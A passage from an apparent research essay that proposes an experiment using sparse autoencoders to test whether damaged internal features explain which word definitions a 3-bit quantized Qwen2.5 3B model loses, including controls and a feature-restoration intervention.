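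Duan's finding that rarer features survive quantization slightly better may not contradict the rare-word results. Duan's test left out the rarest features, which would include any specific to a word like "dirge". The median word in the rare-word study occurs about once in 4.6 million words of English. A rare word's definition may also depend on fairly common features, such as those for music and grief in the case of "dirge".

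No study seems to have tracked whether particular features survive and tested the behaviour that depends on them in the same compressed model. An internal test needs to predict which abilities fail *within* one compressed model. Finding that features and behaviour both decline at lower precision wouldn't be enough, because almost all measures of damage get worse together, as perplexity and definitions did.

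### An experiment to close the gap

The 3-bit version of Qwen2.5 3B would be a good subject, and *Saying, Not Knowing* suggests it for this kind of work. The compressed model still writes fluent English, but it correctly defines only about 200 of the 429 words (47%), down from about 380 (89%). That leaves enough definitions the model lost and kept to compare the two groups. Researchers would first have to check that the version they load for internal measurements shows the same loss.

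They would train SAEs on the original and, for each word it can define, find the features that the definition depends on. To do this, they would feed the original its own correct definition, remove one active feature at a time, and record how far the probability of the key words falls. They might keep the ten features with the largest effects. They would then run both models on the same sentences containing the word and use the original's SAEs to measure how well each of those features survived in the compressed model.

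The main question is whether these survival scores predict which definitions the quantized model loses. They would have to predict this better than the word's frequency and the original model's confidence in the definition, neither of which requires access to the compressed model's hidden states. They should also do better than the scores of ten equally strong features that don't affect the definition. Otherwise, they may only reflect that compression disturbs the model more on some texts than on others. With about 380 words, an AUC above roughly 0.56 would be distinguishable from chance.

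The same data could test the combination hypothesis. If it is right, definitions that depend on many features should fail more often than definitions that depend on few, even when the individual features survived equally well.

An intervention could then test whether the damaged features cause the loss. For a word whose definition has disappeared, the researchers would restore the original's readings in the quantized model:

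$$h' = h + \sum_i \big(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{quantized}}\big)\, d_i,$$

where the sum covers the ten chosen features. If the correct definition becomes likely again, and restoring ten unrelated features has no such effect, then damage to those features probably caused the loss. If it stays unlikely, the cause may lie in later layers, in features that the dictionary lacks, or in the part of the hidden state that the SAE can't reconstruct.
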